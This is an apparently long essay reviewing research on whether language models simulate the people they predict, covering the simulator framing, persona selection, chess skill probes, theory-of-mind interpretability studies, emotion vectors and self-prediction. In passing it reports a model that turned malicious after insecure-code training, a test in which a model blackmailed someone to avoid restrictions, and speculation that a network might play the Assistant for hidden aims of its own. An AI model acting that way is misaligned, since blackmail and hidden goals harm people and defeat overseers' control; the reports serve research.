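In 2022 a writer who uses the name janus proposed thinking of a language model as a *simulator* and of the characters it produces as *simulacra*. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applies this idea to chatbots. In the paper, the simulator is a base model together with a procedure that draws a token from the model's predictions, adds it to the text, and repeats. The characters exist only while this procedure runs. According to the paper, the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own, and a chatbot has no true personality that users could uncover by coaxing it into making threats.

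Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot to an improviser, since it doesn't choose a character in advance and stick to it. Their main example is the game of twenty questions. When a person asks a chatbot to think of an object, it doesn't select one. It gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, and each answer rules out more objects. If the person gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits, but if asked to regenerate that reply, it sometimes names a different object that fits equally well. A person who had thought of an object couldn't do that. Shanahan and colleagues note that the chatbot could do better by recording an object in a hidden monologue.

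They think a chatbot likewise has a range of possible characters at any point in a conversation, each with a probability. This matches the sum over authors, with one difference. A model predicting an existing text can be right or wrong about who wrote it, but when the model generates the text, there may be no fact about which character is writing until it has drawn more tokens.

This procedure moves the text forward in time. It can produce a long conversation in which a character argues, sulks and apologises, without the network's calculations resembling what happens in a person who does those things. Shanahan and colleagues want a vocabulary for describing behaviour, and they take no position on whether a model explicitly represents its characters. Andreas makes stronger claims, which would be false if the network contained no such representations. Neither account requires simulation in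 Hurley's or Goldman's sense.

### The Assistant as one character among many

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models. Marks and colleagues extend the idea to post-trained models. In their persona selection model, pre-training teaches a network to simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. They think the Assistant's traits explain most of what users see, including odd details like Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing about "our ancestors" when a user asked why humans crave sugar.

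On this account, each training example is evidence about the Assistant, and training should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that request. This would explain why a model that Betley and colleagues trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people. Someone who slips security flaws into other people's programs is more likely than most to be malicious. Training on the same code didn't have this broader effect when the requests asked for insecure code, presumably because following an instruction isn't a sign of malice.

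Wang and colleagues studied GPT-4o's internal activity after training of this kind and found a pattern that strongly controlled the harmful behaviour. Strengthening the pattern made the behaviour worse, and suppressing the pattern reduced it. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. This fits the view that the model was using a type of character it already represented, a link that would be hard to show from its behaviour alone.

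Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the network runs the character like an operating system and has no aims of its own. At the other, the network is an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. In between, a simple mechanism might switch between characters in ways that post-training rewarded, so that the whole system pursued an aim that none of its characters had.

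| Account | Main claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Andreas | Models sometimes infer and use representations of an author's beliefs, wants and intentions | Whether the model gets from those states to the text by reasoning as the author does |
| Shanahan and colleagues | We can best describe a chatbot's behaviour as role play, with many possible characters in play at once | Whether the model represents its characters |
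| Marks and colleagues | Post-training selects and refines one character out of those learned in pre-training | Whether anything besides that character has aims |

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a person is a different and harder task than being one. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. For one line, the person who made the list picked 89 and 97, multiplied them and wrote 8,633 first. Anyone predicting the line from left to right sees 8,633 and has to find its factors. This is easy for small numbers, but nobody knows a practical way to do it for the enormous ones that cryptographers use.

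He makes the same point about hashes. A hash function turns a piece of text into a short scrambled code that is easy to compute and, if the function is good, practically impossible to reverse. If a web page gives the hash before the original text, the predictor has to recover the text from the hash, which is nearly impossible even though the writer could easily compute the hash from the text.

Imitating the person who made the list doesn't solve the problem. An imitator could pick two primes, multiply them and write a realistic line, but it would almost never be the right one. It could keep picking new pairs until one gave 8,633, which would be building an inverse model by running a simulation repeatedly. With numbers hundreds of digits long, it would never finish in practice. The forward model is trivial here, and all the difficulty is in inferring which primes the author chose.

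Ordinary writing has the same feature to a lesser degree. A news story reports events that nobody could have predicted, and a polished paragraph may have taken its author all afternoon. Yudkowsky also distinguishes making errors from predicting them. An actress who knows someone well enough can guess his mistakes and include them in her performance without being as error-prone as he is. She is like the predictor in the earlier table who lacks a bias but knows about it and gets the answer from theory.

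Yudkowsky concludes from this that it would be surprising if language models ended up thinking as people do. That doesn't follow so easily. One commenter on his essay objected that the argument is about the training task, while the title makes a claim about what the trained models are. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a related point, that at the level where a language model predicts its next token, a person also predicts their next sensory input. We wouldn't expect that description to explain how a person chooses a restaurant.

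The objection seems right. A perfect predictor would have to factor enormous numbers, but Yudkowsky accepts that real models don't, and a limited predictor may do best on most text by reasoning roughly as the writer did. His examples still show that the training task keeps rewarding improvement beyond the writers' abilities, and that a perfect predictor couldn't just be a collection of imitated authors.

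### Producing the behaviour and running the process

Predicting a text can also require much less than writing it. Someone who has read enough letters of complaint can predict that a new one will end by asking for a reply, without knowing what went wrong. Andreas acknowledges that a model of purely grammatical patterns might explain some of the results he describes. A model that predicts an author correctly may therefore be doing more than the author did, less, or something different.

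Yudkowsky argues that a person can predict how a piece of flint will chip without first becoming able to behave like any piece of flint and then working out which one to be. This resembles Dennett's argument about the suspension bridge, to which Heal and Goldman replied that a person is much more like another person than like a bridge. Someone who thinks language models simulate writers can use that reply only if the models already reason enough like us.

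A base model may sometimes be unable to simulate a text's author because it makes a fixed number of calculations for each token. Andreas points out that working out how to reach a goal often requires an open-ended search through branching possibilities, which such a network can't do in general. If a chess player thinks for half an hour before a move, a network that has to predict the move in one pass must use a shortcut. Writing out intermediate steps loosens this limit, so a model that produces a long chain of thought could follow the player's reasoning more closely. It could also use the extra steps to reason about the player without reproducing the player's thinking.

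When a character played by a language model gets something wrong, the mistake may be part of the portrayal or may come from the network's own limits. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which someone says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may have believed it too. Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot that names France as the World Cup champions because its training ended before Argentina won in 2022. It sounds like an honest person whose knowledge is out of date, though nobody asked it to play one. When a model plays someone who reasons badly, a wrong answer is good evidence that it has modelled that person only if the same model answers correctly when playing someone else. Andreas's example of Pat and the bowling ball passes this test, because the model got the physics right when Pat was a physicist.

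### What a chess model learns about its players

Chess is a good place to look for a model of the author, because the players whose moves make up a game record have a measured level of skill. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Karvonen studied a network that had learned to predict the next character in records of games between people. Knowing good moves helps such a network predict a strong player's next move, but a weak player's next move is easier to predict if the network can tell that the player is weak.

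The players had Elo ratings, which are calculated from their results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the available points in their games, and a player rated 500 points above should score about 95%. Karvonen used the ratings to train a probe to estimate the white player's rating from the network's internal activity between turns 25 and 35, because the moves before then would reveal too little about skill. Even at that stage, players rated 1700 and 1900 are hard to tell apart because they will often play the same move.

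Karvonen therefore gave the probe an easier task, sorting players into those rated below 1550 and those rated above 2050. For comparison, he trained the same kind of probe on an untrained network with random connections, because even a random network carries some information about the moves it receives, and a probe might learn to judge skill from that. The probe on the trained network did significantly better. Learning to predict moves had apparently led the network to organise information about skill in a way that a probe could read more easily.

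Karvonen also used probes to look for the board position. These were most accurate at a different depth in the network than the probes for skill. He suggests that the network computes the position and a range of possible moves while separately estimating the player's skill, and that this estimate then influences which move it selects in its final layers.

If he is right, the network predicts a beginner's moves roughly as a grandmaster might. It uses one mechanism to find moves for all players, then adjusts the choice to suit the player. The shared mechanism looks like simulation, but the adjustment requires information about what weaker players choose, which looks like theory. His account would also answer, at least for chess, the worry that a model can change only what an imagined person knows, because skill affects how well someone chooses even when all the relevant facts are visible on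 the board.

Changing the estimate of skill during a game could show whether it affects the moves, which the probes can't do. If it does, raising the estimate should make the moves stronger and lowering it should make them weaker. For the result to count as a change in skill, the weaker moves should also look like a beginner's mistakes, since any damage to the network would make it play worse.

### Random and shared mistakes

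A model that has learned from weak players can play better than they do. Suppose that in some position 40% of players choose the best move and 10% choose each of six bad ones. A model that predicts these players accurately will give the best move a probability of 40%. If we draw moves in proportion to the model's probabilities, it will play like a typical member of the group. But if we always take the most probable move, it will play the best one, which most of the players missed.

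This works because the players make different mistakes. If 40% still find the best move but 55% fall into the same trap, the most probable move is the trap. Many systems also allow an intermediate setting, which makes the more probable options even more probable. Squaring every probability and rescaling has this effect.

| How the system picks its move | Chance of the best move if mistakes are scattered | Chance of the best move if most players fall into one trap |
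|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the probabilities | 40% | 40% |
| After squaring the probabilities | 73% | 34% |
| Always the most probable | 100% | 0% |

Averaging over many people therefore removes random errors and exaggerates common ones. The second effect appears in the results of Lin and colleagues, who selected questions whose most common answer online is wrong. With ordinary prompts, every model they tested tended to answer wrongly, and larger models did so more often than smaller ones. We should expect this if larger models predict internet text better. We can infer little from it about ordinary questions, where the most common answer is usually right.

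The same reasoning applies to predictions of human judgement. Most people who try Wason's selection task fail to turn over the 2, so a model that always gives the most probable answer will fail too, even though some people get it right. It will also leave out the slips people make when they are tired or distracted. Its answers will seem to come from a typical person with the common biases, but they will be far more consistent than any real individual's. To portray the variety of a population, the model has to sample answers in proportion to their probabilities.

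An uncommon bias can disappear just as a slip does, because few of the people being averaged share it. A model can recover the bias only if the text contains some sign of who is speaking, which shifts the first factor of the sum towards people who have it. The chess network's estimate of skill is useful for this reason. Without it, the network would have to predict every player's moves as a blend of all players' moves.

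### Does post-training narrow the range of characters?

Post-training clearly changes which character a model plays by default, but it doesn't necessarily remove the others. On one view that Marks and colleagues discuss, training a model on new examples is much like giving it new evidence about the author, so some authors become more probable and others less. Suppose this training makes careless authors a thousand times less likely relative to careful ones. If a careless author is ten times as likely as a careful one to write each line of a prompt, three such lines would restore the original odds.

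Some of the evidence fits this view. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. Pushing a model away from the Assistant's end made it respond as if it were not an AI, and emotional conversations could also push it that way. The same direction existed before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. Minder and colleagues (2025) found that under 1% of the internal features they examined were specific to the post-trained model. Claude Opus 4.6 also behaves much like a base model outside the chat format. When Marks and colleagues gave it a request for a poem about cats without that format, it continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file.

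But the Assistant's traits sometimes appear where the Assistant isn't speaking. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task chosen by a coin flip. Heads means a simple question about dice, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water. The message stops just before the user reports how the coin landed, and the model has to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, which varied the tasks and swapped heads and tails, it consistently favoured the result that led to the task the Assistant prefers. The base model usually gave each result a probability of about half.

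This resembles an egocentric error, because the model was predicting what the user would write and its prediction leaned towards what the Assistant would like to be true. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The network itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, it may have learned to expect stories that turn out as the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to every character the network plays. The second explanation wouldn't involve attributing the Assistant's preferences to the user, so the resemblance may be superficial.

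Post-training can also stop a model from writing some texts at all. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a document with instructions for making anthrax, the model changed the subject every time, although nothing in the document suggested a conversation with an assistant. So the model doesn't fully portray a person who would write the rest of that document, at least with that prompt. Marks and colleagues compare such a change to a filter on a simulation's output, which would leave the character intact but block some of its words.

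A model trained to appear ignorant might also satisfy the training by switching characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Both would give the same answers about the Olympics, but Bob would also be ignorant of everything else that had happened since 2020.

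This evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's researchers studying their own models, and it concerns preferences and refusals more than reasoning. A model could still write convincing dialogue for a confused person while making that person's decisions a little too sensible. To test for this, researchers would have to give a base model and its post-trained version the same descriptions of people who reason badly, and compare both sets of predictions with what such people choose.

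## Do language models reuse their own processing to work out what others believe and feel?

If language models simulate people in the strict sense, they should use the same processing to produce their own answers and to work out what other people believe, feel and choose. False-belief scores can't show whether they do, because a model could give the same answers by following a rule such as "people know what they have seen". High scores are also common now. Strachan and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 equalled or beat people on some tests of mindreading. In *Testing Simulation Theory in LLMs’ Theory of Mind*, Aoki and Kawahara (2025) gave 200 false-belief stories to two models from 2024. Llama-3.1-70B answered 198 correctly and Qwen2.5-72B answered 196.

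Broader tests are harder. In *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2026) used four-option questions about characters' beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge. Llama-3-70B answered 81% correctly for conversations and 66% for short narratives. Newer models would probably do better but, as the transparent popcorn bag example showed, a model can score well with a method that fails when the scenario changes slightly.

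### Looking up a belief

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how three models work out what characters believe in very simple stories. In one such story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model must then say what Carla believes the cup contains.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each word it holds a list of numbers, its internal activity at that word, and every layer updates the list, partly by copying information from earlier words. In Llama-3-70B, Prakash and colleagues found these steps:

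1. The model marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are second (layers 20 to 34).
2. At the word for each drink, it stores the marks of the character and object that go with it (layers 33 to 38).
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup. The model copies their marks to the last word before the answer and matches them with the stored ones, which gives it the mark "second drink" (layers 34 to 52).
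4. It uses that mark to find the word "coffee" and copies it forward as the answer (layers 52 to 56).

The evidence comes from interventions. Prakash and colleagues ran the model on a second story, with new drinks and the characters in the opposite order, so that the right answer was "tea" and the tea came first. They then copied the activity at the last word of that run into the run on the original story, where beer came first. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. This makes sense if the copied activity represented "the first drink" and had not yet been converted into a particular word.

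If the story says that Bob can see what Carla does, the model has to attribute her knowledge to Bob. It seems to do this by attaching another mark to the sentence about who can see whom, then using that mark to retrieve information about Carla when asked about Bob. Prakash and colleagues are less sure of this part because stories with only two characters can't show exactly what information the model retrieves.

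None of these steps looks much like simulating Bob. The last one resembles the rule that the four-year-olds in Wimmer's experiments seemed to use, that people know what they have seen. The model does reuse a method for looking up facts, because earlier studies found similar marks in models that were only tracking which things in a text went together. But predicting people from a theory would also require looking up facts in a story, so using the same method for facts and beliefs doesn't favour simulation.

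Simulation is also of little use in these stories. Carla believes the cup contains what she put in it, and the models were instructed to answer "unknown" when a character was unaware of something. Simulation would be more useful if Carla had to infer something, as Heal's doctor does from the symptoms. A model might look up what Carla knows in this way and then use its own reasoning to work out what she would conclude.

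### The facts and the character's belief

When a character in a story misses a change, what the character believes differs from what is true. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for representations of both inside Mistral-7B, a small model. They used stories from the BigToM dataset. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she is busy. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other.

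Zhu and colleagues gave the model each story followed by a statement (for example, that the pitcher contained oat milk) and trained probes on its internal activity. Probes in many parts of the network could predict whether the statement was true. Most probes predicted whether Noor believed it no better than chance, but some in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. So the model represented her belief separately from the facts, though in far fewer parts of the network.

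The paper's title calls the first kind of representation the model's belief about "self", because the model has read the whole story. That label is generous, since any reader would need to represent what is true in the story, and this representation needn't belong to a self that the model contrasts with Noor.

The stories do give us a chance to look for egocentric errors. If a model fails to set aside what it has read, it should do well when Noor sees the swap and badly when she misses it. Zhu and colleagues report these scores, where guessing would give 50%:

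| Model | What does the character believe? (saw the change) | What does the character believe? (missed it) | What will the character do? (saw the change) | What will the character do? (missed it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 33% | 92% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 69% | 97% | 19% |
| Claude-2 | 88% | 75% | 95% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 98% | 98% | 81% |

Mistral-7B makes the expected error. When the character missed the change, the model answered correctly only a third of the time, usually attributing the true state of affairs to her. But almond milk is also the last milk the story mentions, so a model that tends to answer with an object's latest state would make the same mistakes without confusing her belief with its own. Aoki and Kawahara later found almost none of these errors when they tested Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on these belief questions.

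The gap between the belief and action questions is harder to reconcile with simulation. When the character missed the change, GPT-3.5 gave the right belief 69% of the time but the right action only 19% of the time, so it often failed to use a belief that it could state when asked. Someone who imagined believing that the pitcher held oat milk would act on that belief. Perhaps the action question didn't prompt the model to work out the belief, which is the worry Wagner and colleagues raise about tests that make the need for mindreading obvious.

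Zhu and colleagues also strengthened Mistral-7B's internal signal that Noor believed a statement, but this hardly changed its answers. Weakening the signal that the statement was true raised the model's score on false beliefs from 33% to 49%. Steering the model along a direction that separated the two signals, favouring statements that Noor believed but that were false, raised it to 66%. The score on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%, but the share of stories for which the model got both versions right rose from 31% to 58%, so the model became better at telling the versions apart.

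In a second small model, DeepSeek-7B, the same method raised the score on false beliefs from 47% to 74% but lowered the score on true beliefs from 73% to 63%. The share of cases where the model got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%, so in this model the intervention seems mostly to have replaced errors about false beliefs with errors about true ones.

A simulation theorist would expect a strong signal about the facts to interfere with working out what someone else believes, just as our own knowledge interferes when we imagine being someone who lacks it. The results for Mistral-7B fit that expectation, but they also fit a system that represents two answers and gives one of them too much weight, whatever method it used to work out Noor's belief.

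### Putting the model in Noor's place

Aoki and Kawahara designed a more direct test. If a model works out what Noor believes by putting itself in her position, they reasoned, its internal activity while reading about Noor should contain the activity it would have if it were in her position. They used the BigToM stories and had another model, GPT-4o mini, rewrite them in the second person:

| Version | What the story includes | Right answer |
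|---|---|---|
| Noor misses the swap | The swap, and that she doesn't see it | Oat milk |
| "You", without the swap | Only what Noor knows in the version above | Oat milk |
| Noor sees the swap | The swap, and that she sees it | Almond milk |
| "You", with the swap | Everything in the version above | Almond milk |

They recorded the model's activity at the last word before its answer, both for the stories in which the character misses the change and for the "you" stories without the change. Using 80% of the false-belief stories that the model had answered correctly, they then fitted a linear map, W, from the first kind of activity to the second. If *x* is the activity for Noor's story, W*x* estimates the activity for the same situation told about "you".

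A good map would show only that the two are related, so Aoki and Kawahara also tested whether the model uses this information. While it was answering the question about Noor's false belief, they changed its activity from *x*₀ to the *x* that minimised

‖W*x* − *ỹ*‖² + α‖*x* − *x*₀‖²

where *ỹ* is the activity for the "you" story with the swap. The first term makes the estimated first-person activity look like that of someone who saw the swap. The second keeps the change small, and α sets how much that matters. If the model relies on the first-person information, it should now say that Noor believes the pitcher holds almond milk.

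The map has far more adjustable values than there were stories to fit it to, so it might fit new stories badly. Aoki and Kawahara therefore repeated the intervention using the "you" story *without* the swap as the target, which ideally shouldn't change the answer. Their net effect is the share of answers that flipped in the main test minus the share that flipped in this control. It would be 1 if every answer flipped in the main test and none did in the control.

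The largest net effect was 0.23 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.20 for Qwen2.5-72B, or about nine and eight stories, respectively, out of about 40 test stories for each model. Aoki and Kawahara conclude that simulation theory "may partially explain" how these models infer others' mental states, but acknowledge that the models may also use other methods, such as simple heuristics.

These figures are also the best of 176 for each model, because Aoki and Kawahara tried every combination of 16 layers and 11 values of α. Most combinations had little or no effect, and a few had effects of about 0.1 in the wrong direction. A combination picked because it did best on 40 stories will usually do less well on new ones. Qwen's result is a little more reassuring than Llama's, because the neighbouring values of α at the same layer gave effects of 0.15 and 0.17 for Qwen, compared with 0.05 and 0.12 for Llama.

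### A perspective or an answer?

Even if the effect is real, the intervention may have given the model an answer instead of a perspective. Both effects peaked at layer 75 of 80, at the last word before the answer. In Prakash and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3-70B, a close relative of one of these models, the answer had already reached that position by layer 56. The layers may not correspond exactly, because Aoki and Kawahara's models chose a letter and Prakash and colleagues' gave a word. Still, at layer 75 the activity for "you saw the swap" very probably includes "almond milk". Putting it into the run about Noor could change the answer without changing how the model represents her situation.

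Aoki and Kawahara partly guarded against this by averaging the activity for each "you" story over both orders of the options. This removes the letter of the right answer ("a" or "b") from the activity, but not the answer itself, such as "almond milk".

Llama-3.1-70B also showed a net effect of 0.18 at layer 45, where the answer may not yet have been available. An effect at that layer would be better evidence of a perspective, but this one corresponds to only about seven stories. Qwen2.5-72B showed no net effect above 0.05 at layer 60 or earlier.

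Two further controls would help. Researchers could take the target activity from a story with no person in it, which says only that the pitcher contains almond milk and asks what is in it. If this flipped as many answers, the effect would not depend on the first-person framing. They could also ask further questions after the intervention, such as whether Noor would be surprised by the taste. The answers to these questions should change along with the answer about the milk if the intervention transfers the perspective of someone who saw the swap, but should mostly stay the same if it transfers only the answer about the milk.

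A more basic problem with treating the "you" stories as the model's own case is that they give the model a character to play. Llama-3.1-70B has never worked in a coffee shop, but the story begins by telling it that it is a barista. The experiment therefore compares a character called Noor with a character called "you". Similar activity in the two cases could come from one method of tracking characters that involves nothing specific to the model itself.

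### Asking for another person's perspective

If models can simulate people but don't always do so, asking them to might improve their answers. Wilf and colleagues' method, SimToM, first has the model remove whatever the character doesn't know from the story, then answer the question from what is left. This is very close to Gordon's idea of disconnecting a fact that someone doesn't know. Once the swap is removed from Noor's story, a model that only reports what the pitcher contains will give the correct answer, oat milk.

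The second step is a simulation in a fairly clear sense, because the model answers questions as it ordinarily would, using someone else's information. But the method imposes this procedure from outside, so it doesn't show that a model does anything similar when it reads the whole story and answers at once. The first step also requires judging what Noor could have seen, and a rule about seeing and knowing would be enough for that.

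Shinoda and colleagues tried a simpler method that doesn't depend on a change in the facts. They started the model's reply with "Let's put ourselves in Sally's shoes", substituting the relevant name, and let the model continue. For comparison, they started other replies with an invitation to think step by step.

| Model and test | Answers directly | Starts with "step by step" | Starts with the character's shoes |
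|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, conversations | 54.9% | 64.0% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, narratives | 49.2% | 54.6% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, conversations | 81.4% | 80.0% | 83.1% |
| Llama-3-70B, narratives | 66.0% | 61.3% | 68.0% |

For the smaller model, most of the gain on conversations and about half of the gain on narratives also came from the step-by-step opening, which doesn't mention anyone's perspective. The larger model gained only about two points. Putting the same sentence in the request instead of at the start of the reply often didn't help. GPT-4o mini, for example, fell from 77.7% to 77.4% on conversations and from 60.2% to 56.3% on narratives.

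The wording affected accuracy in ways that have little to do with perspective. When Shinoda and colleagues replaced the character's name with "others", Llama-3-8B's accuracy on conversations fell from 62.8% to 29.4%. A slightly different phrase, "shoes of others", lowered it to 16.2%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A missing name alone shouldn't make a model worse than chance, so the phrase probably disrupted how it gave its answers.

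Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the opening helps because it leads the model to write reasoning that better explains its final choice. They asked GPT-4o mini to compare pairs of replies on how well the reasoning explained the choice, and the replies it preferred tended to come from the kinds of question on which accuracy had improved most. But either sort of reasoning could produce this effect. For example, "Sally has just lost her job, and people in that position worry about money" applies a generalisation about people, even if it follows an invitation to imagine being Sally.

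### Emotions on both sides of a conversation

The best evidence so far for shared machinery concerns emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. This gave a direction, or *vector*, for each emotion, which they could strengthen or weaken while the model was doing something else.

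Although these vectors came from stories about other people, they affected what the Assistant chose. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. Strengthening the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, enough for the model to choose it about 77% of the time over an activity that had been rated equally. Strengthening "hostile" lowered the rating by 303 points. In a test where an earlier version of the model could blackmail someone to avoid restrictions, strengthening "desperate" made blackmail more common and strengthening "calm" made it rarer.

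This looks a little like the experiments on disgust, in which the same brain region responded to feeling an emotion and to seeing it. Sofroniew and colleagues then examined conversations in which the user and the Assistant had different emotions, and recorded how the model represented each speaker's emotion during each speaker's turn. They found two sets of representations:

| | The user's emotion | The Assistant's emotion |
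|---|---|---|
| During the user's turn | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| During the Assistant's turn | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The model represents an angry user during the user's turn in nearly the same way as an angry Assistant during the Assistant's turn. But while the Assistant is speaking, the model represents the user's anger along a direction nearly perpendicular to the one for the Assistant's anger, so strengthening one would barely affect the other. The same pattern appeared when "Person 1" and "Person 2" replaced the user and the Assistant. The vectors from the stories were closer to those for the present speaker than to those for the other speaker.

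The model uses shared representations for itself and other people, at least when it predicts what each will say. These could help it predict an angry user's words in much the way it produces an angry Assistant's. But it doesn't seem to mirror the user's anger when it replies. The "other speaker" representations also appear to include something about how the present speaker might react, which is useful for writing a reply but different from sharing the feeling. The "other speaker" and "present speaker" representations are arranged in much the same way, with fear near anxiety and far from joy, so a common process could still produce both.

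The direction of reuse also differs from that in people. When people simulate disgust, they reuse a mechanism that mainly serves their own feelings. A language model learns to represent the emotions of authors and characters in pre-training, before there is an Assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues think the emotion representations are largely inherited from that stage. If so, the Assistant is reusing representations that the model developed to predict other people, rather than using its own emotions to understand them.

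*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) denies that Claude has functional emotions. It argues that emotions in living things change how an animal processes information, for instance by narrowing its attention or speeding up its decisions, and that Sofroniew and colleagues have shown only that the model represents emotional *concepts*. If that is right, the sharing is weaker evidence for simulation, because a theory of emotions would contain the same concepts. The paper also claims that the representations don't shift motivational state, which is hard to reconcile with their effects on preferences and blackmail. Concepts alone might have such effects, though, just as a novelist can use her idea of desperation to decide what her characters do without being desperate herself.

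One of the experiments shows that a representation can follow the model's assessment of a situation instead of a person's feelings. A user writes that he feels great after taking Tylenol for his pain. When the dose was 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000, the "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers, even while the model was processing the user's cheerful message. It would have been an egocentric error if the model had said that the user was frightened. But the model could keep its assessment of the danger separate from the feelings it attributed to him, and the vector's activity alone doesn't show that it failed to do so.

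The coin-flip experiment described earlier is a better candidate, because the model's prediction of what a user would write did lean towards what the Assistant prefers. However, that result has other possible explanations.

### Can a model predict itself?

To simulate another person, a model must run its own decision-making without acting on the result. The simplest test is whether a model can do this to predict its own behavior.

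In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about their own hypothetical answers. For example, they gave a model a sequence of numbers and asked whether its next number would be odd or even, or gave it a sentence to complete and asked what the second letter of its reply would be. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Asking for a property of the reply instead of the reply itself kept the model from ignoring the hypothetical and answering as usual.

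Before training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer to each kind of question. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on sets of questions it hadn't trained on. Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o to predict Llama-3.1-70B, using the same number and mix of examples that they had used to train Llama to predict itself. Llama still predicted itself better than GPT-4o predicted it, by 17 percentage points, although GPT-4o is generally the stronger model.

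Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might predict its own answers by *self-simulation*. If asked whether its answer to a question would be an even number, it would compute the answer internally, check whether it was even, and report only that. They call this a hypothesis. Their experiments tested whether models have special access to their own behaviour, but did not identify how models get that access.

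*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models trained on different data may differ in ways that give one an advantage, even if neither can introspect. GPT-4o might be badly suited to learning Llama's habits. A second experiment by Binder and colleagues is less open to this objection because it doesn't compare one model's abilities with another's. They took a model that could predict its own behaviour and trained it to behave differently, without further training on self-prediction. Its predictions followed its new behaviour instead of its old behaviour, including in kinds of situation the new training hadn't covered. Self-simulation explains this result naturally.

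The ability was also narrow. Models couldn't predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and training them on self-prediction didn't make them better at related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves. So a model may be able to run a short piece of its own processing on a hypothetical question, but this is much simpler than imagining what another person would decide after thinking for an hour. A model that can simulate itself also doesn't necessarily use self-simulation to predict other people.

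Binder and colleagues' design could be used to test whether a model predicts another model by simulating it with its own processing. If GPT-4o predicts Llama this way, its wrong predictions should match the answers GPT-4o would have given itself more often than chance would explain. A researcher would have to allow for answers that all models tend to give, since GPT-4o could predict those for Llama without drawing on its own behaviour.

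### Separating reuse from stored knowledge

A stronger test would give a model a quirk that nobody has written about. Suppose researchers trained a model to choose a guaranteed $5 over a 50% chance of $12 only when the offer comes on a Tuesday. No text describes people behaving this way, so the model's stored knowledge should give it no reason to expect this of a stranger. The researchers would then describe a stranger, mention the day, and ask the model what the stranger will choose. If the model predicts a stranger's choices with the same machinery it uses to make its own, its predictions should also depend on the day. This test applies the shared-bias condition to a bias whose origin the researchers know exactly.

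A shift in the predictions wouldn't settle the matter by itself, because the training might just make "take the $5" a likelier reply whenever a text mentions Tuesday. The researchers could guard against this as Binder and colleagues did, by asking about a property of the choice, such as whether it guarantees that the stranger will end the day with an odd number of dollars. They should also include a stranger who always gambles. If the model can correct a simulation using information about a particular person, its predictions should show the quirk for ordinary strangers but not for this one.

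The training might also teach the model that people in general behave oddly on Tuesdays, which would shift its predictions without any simulation. Researchers could reduce the risk of mistaking this for simulation with the kind of intervention proposed at the start, this time suppressing the internal activity that makes the model's own choice depend on the day. They would also have to check that the model still represents which day it is. If suppressing the activity removes the quirk from the model's own choices but not from its predictions, the quirk in the predictions must come from something other than that activity.

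## Do language models expect people to be more rational than they are?

Psychologists have written a great deal about how people gamble, so a language model could predict the usual biases by applying what it has read, even if it doesn't share them. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five models on this in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*. When the strongest models reasoned before answering, they predicted that people would almost always take the option worth more on average, though people often don't.

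### Three questions about gambles

Liu and colleagues used choices13k, a collection of 13,006 problems in which people chose between two gambles. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each. The researchers kept the 9,831 problems that showed people all the probabilities and gave them feedback. They described each problem to the models as a choice between two gambling machines, and set three tasks:

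1. Predict which machine a person will choose.
2. Predict what percentage of people will choose each machine.
3. Choose a machine.

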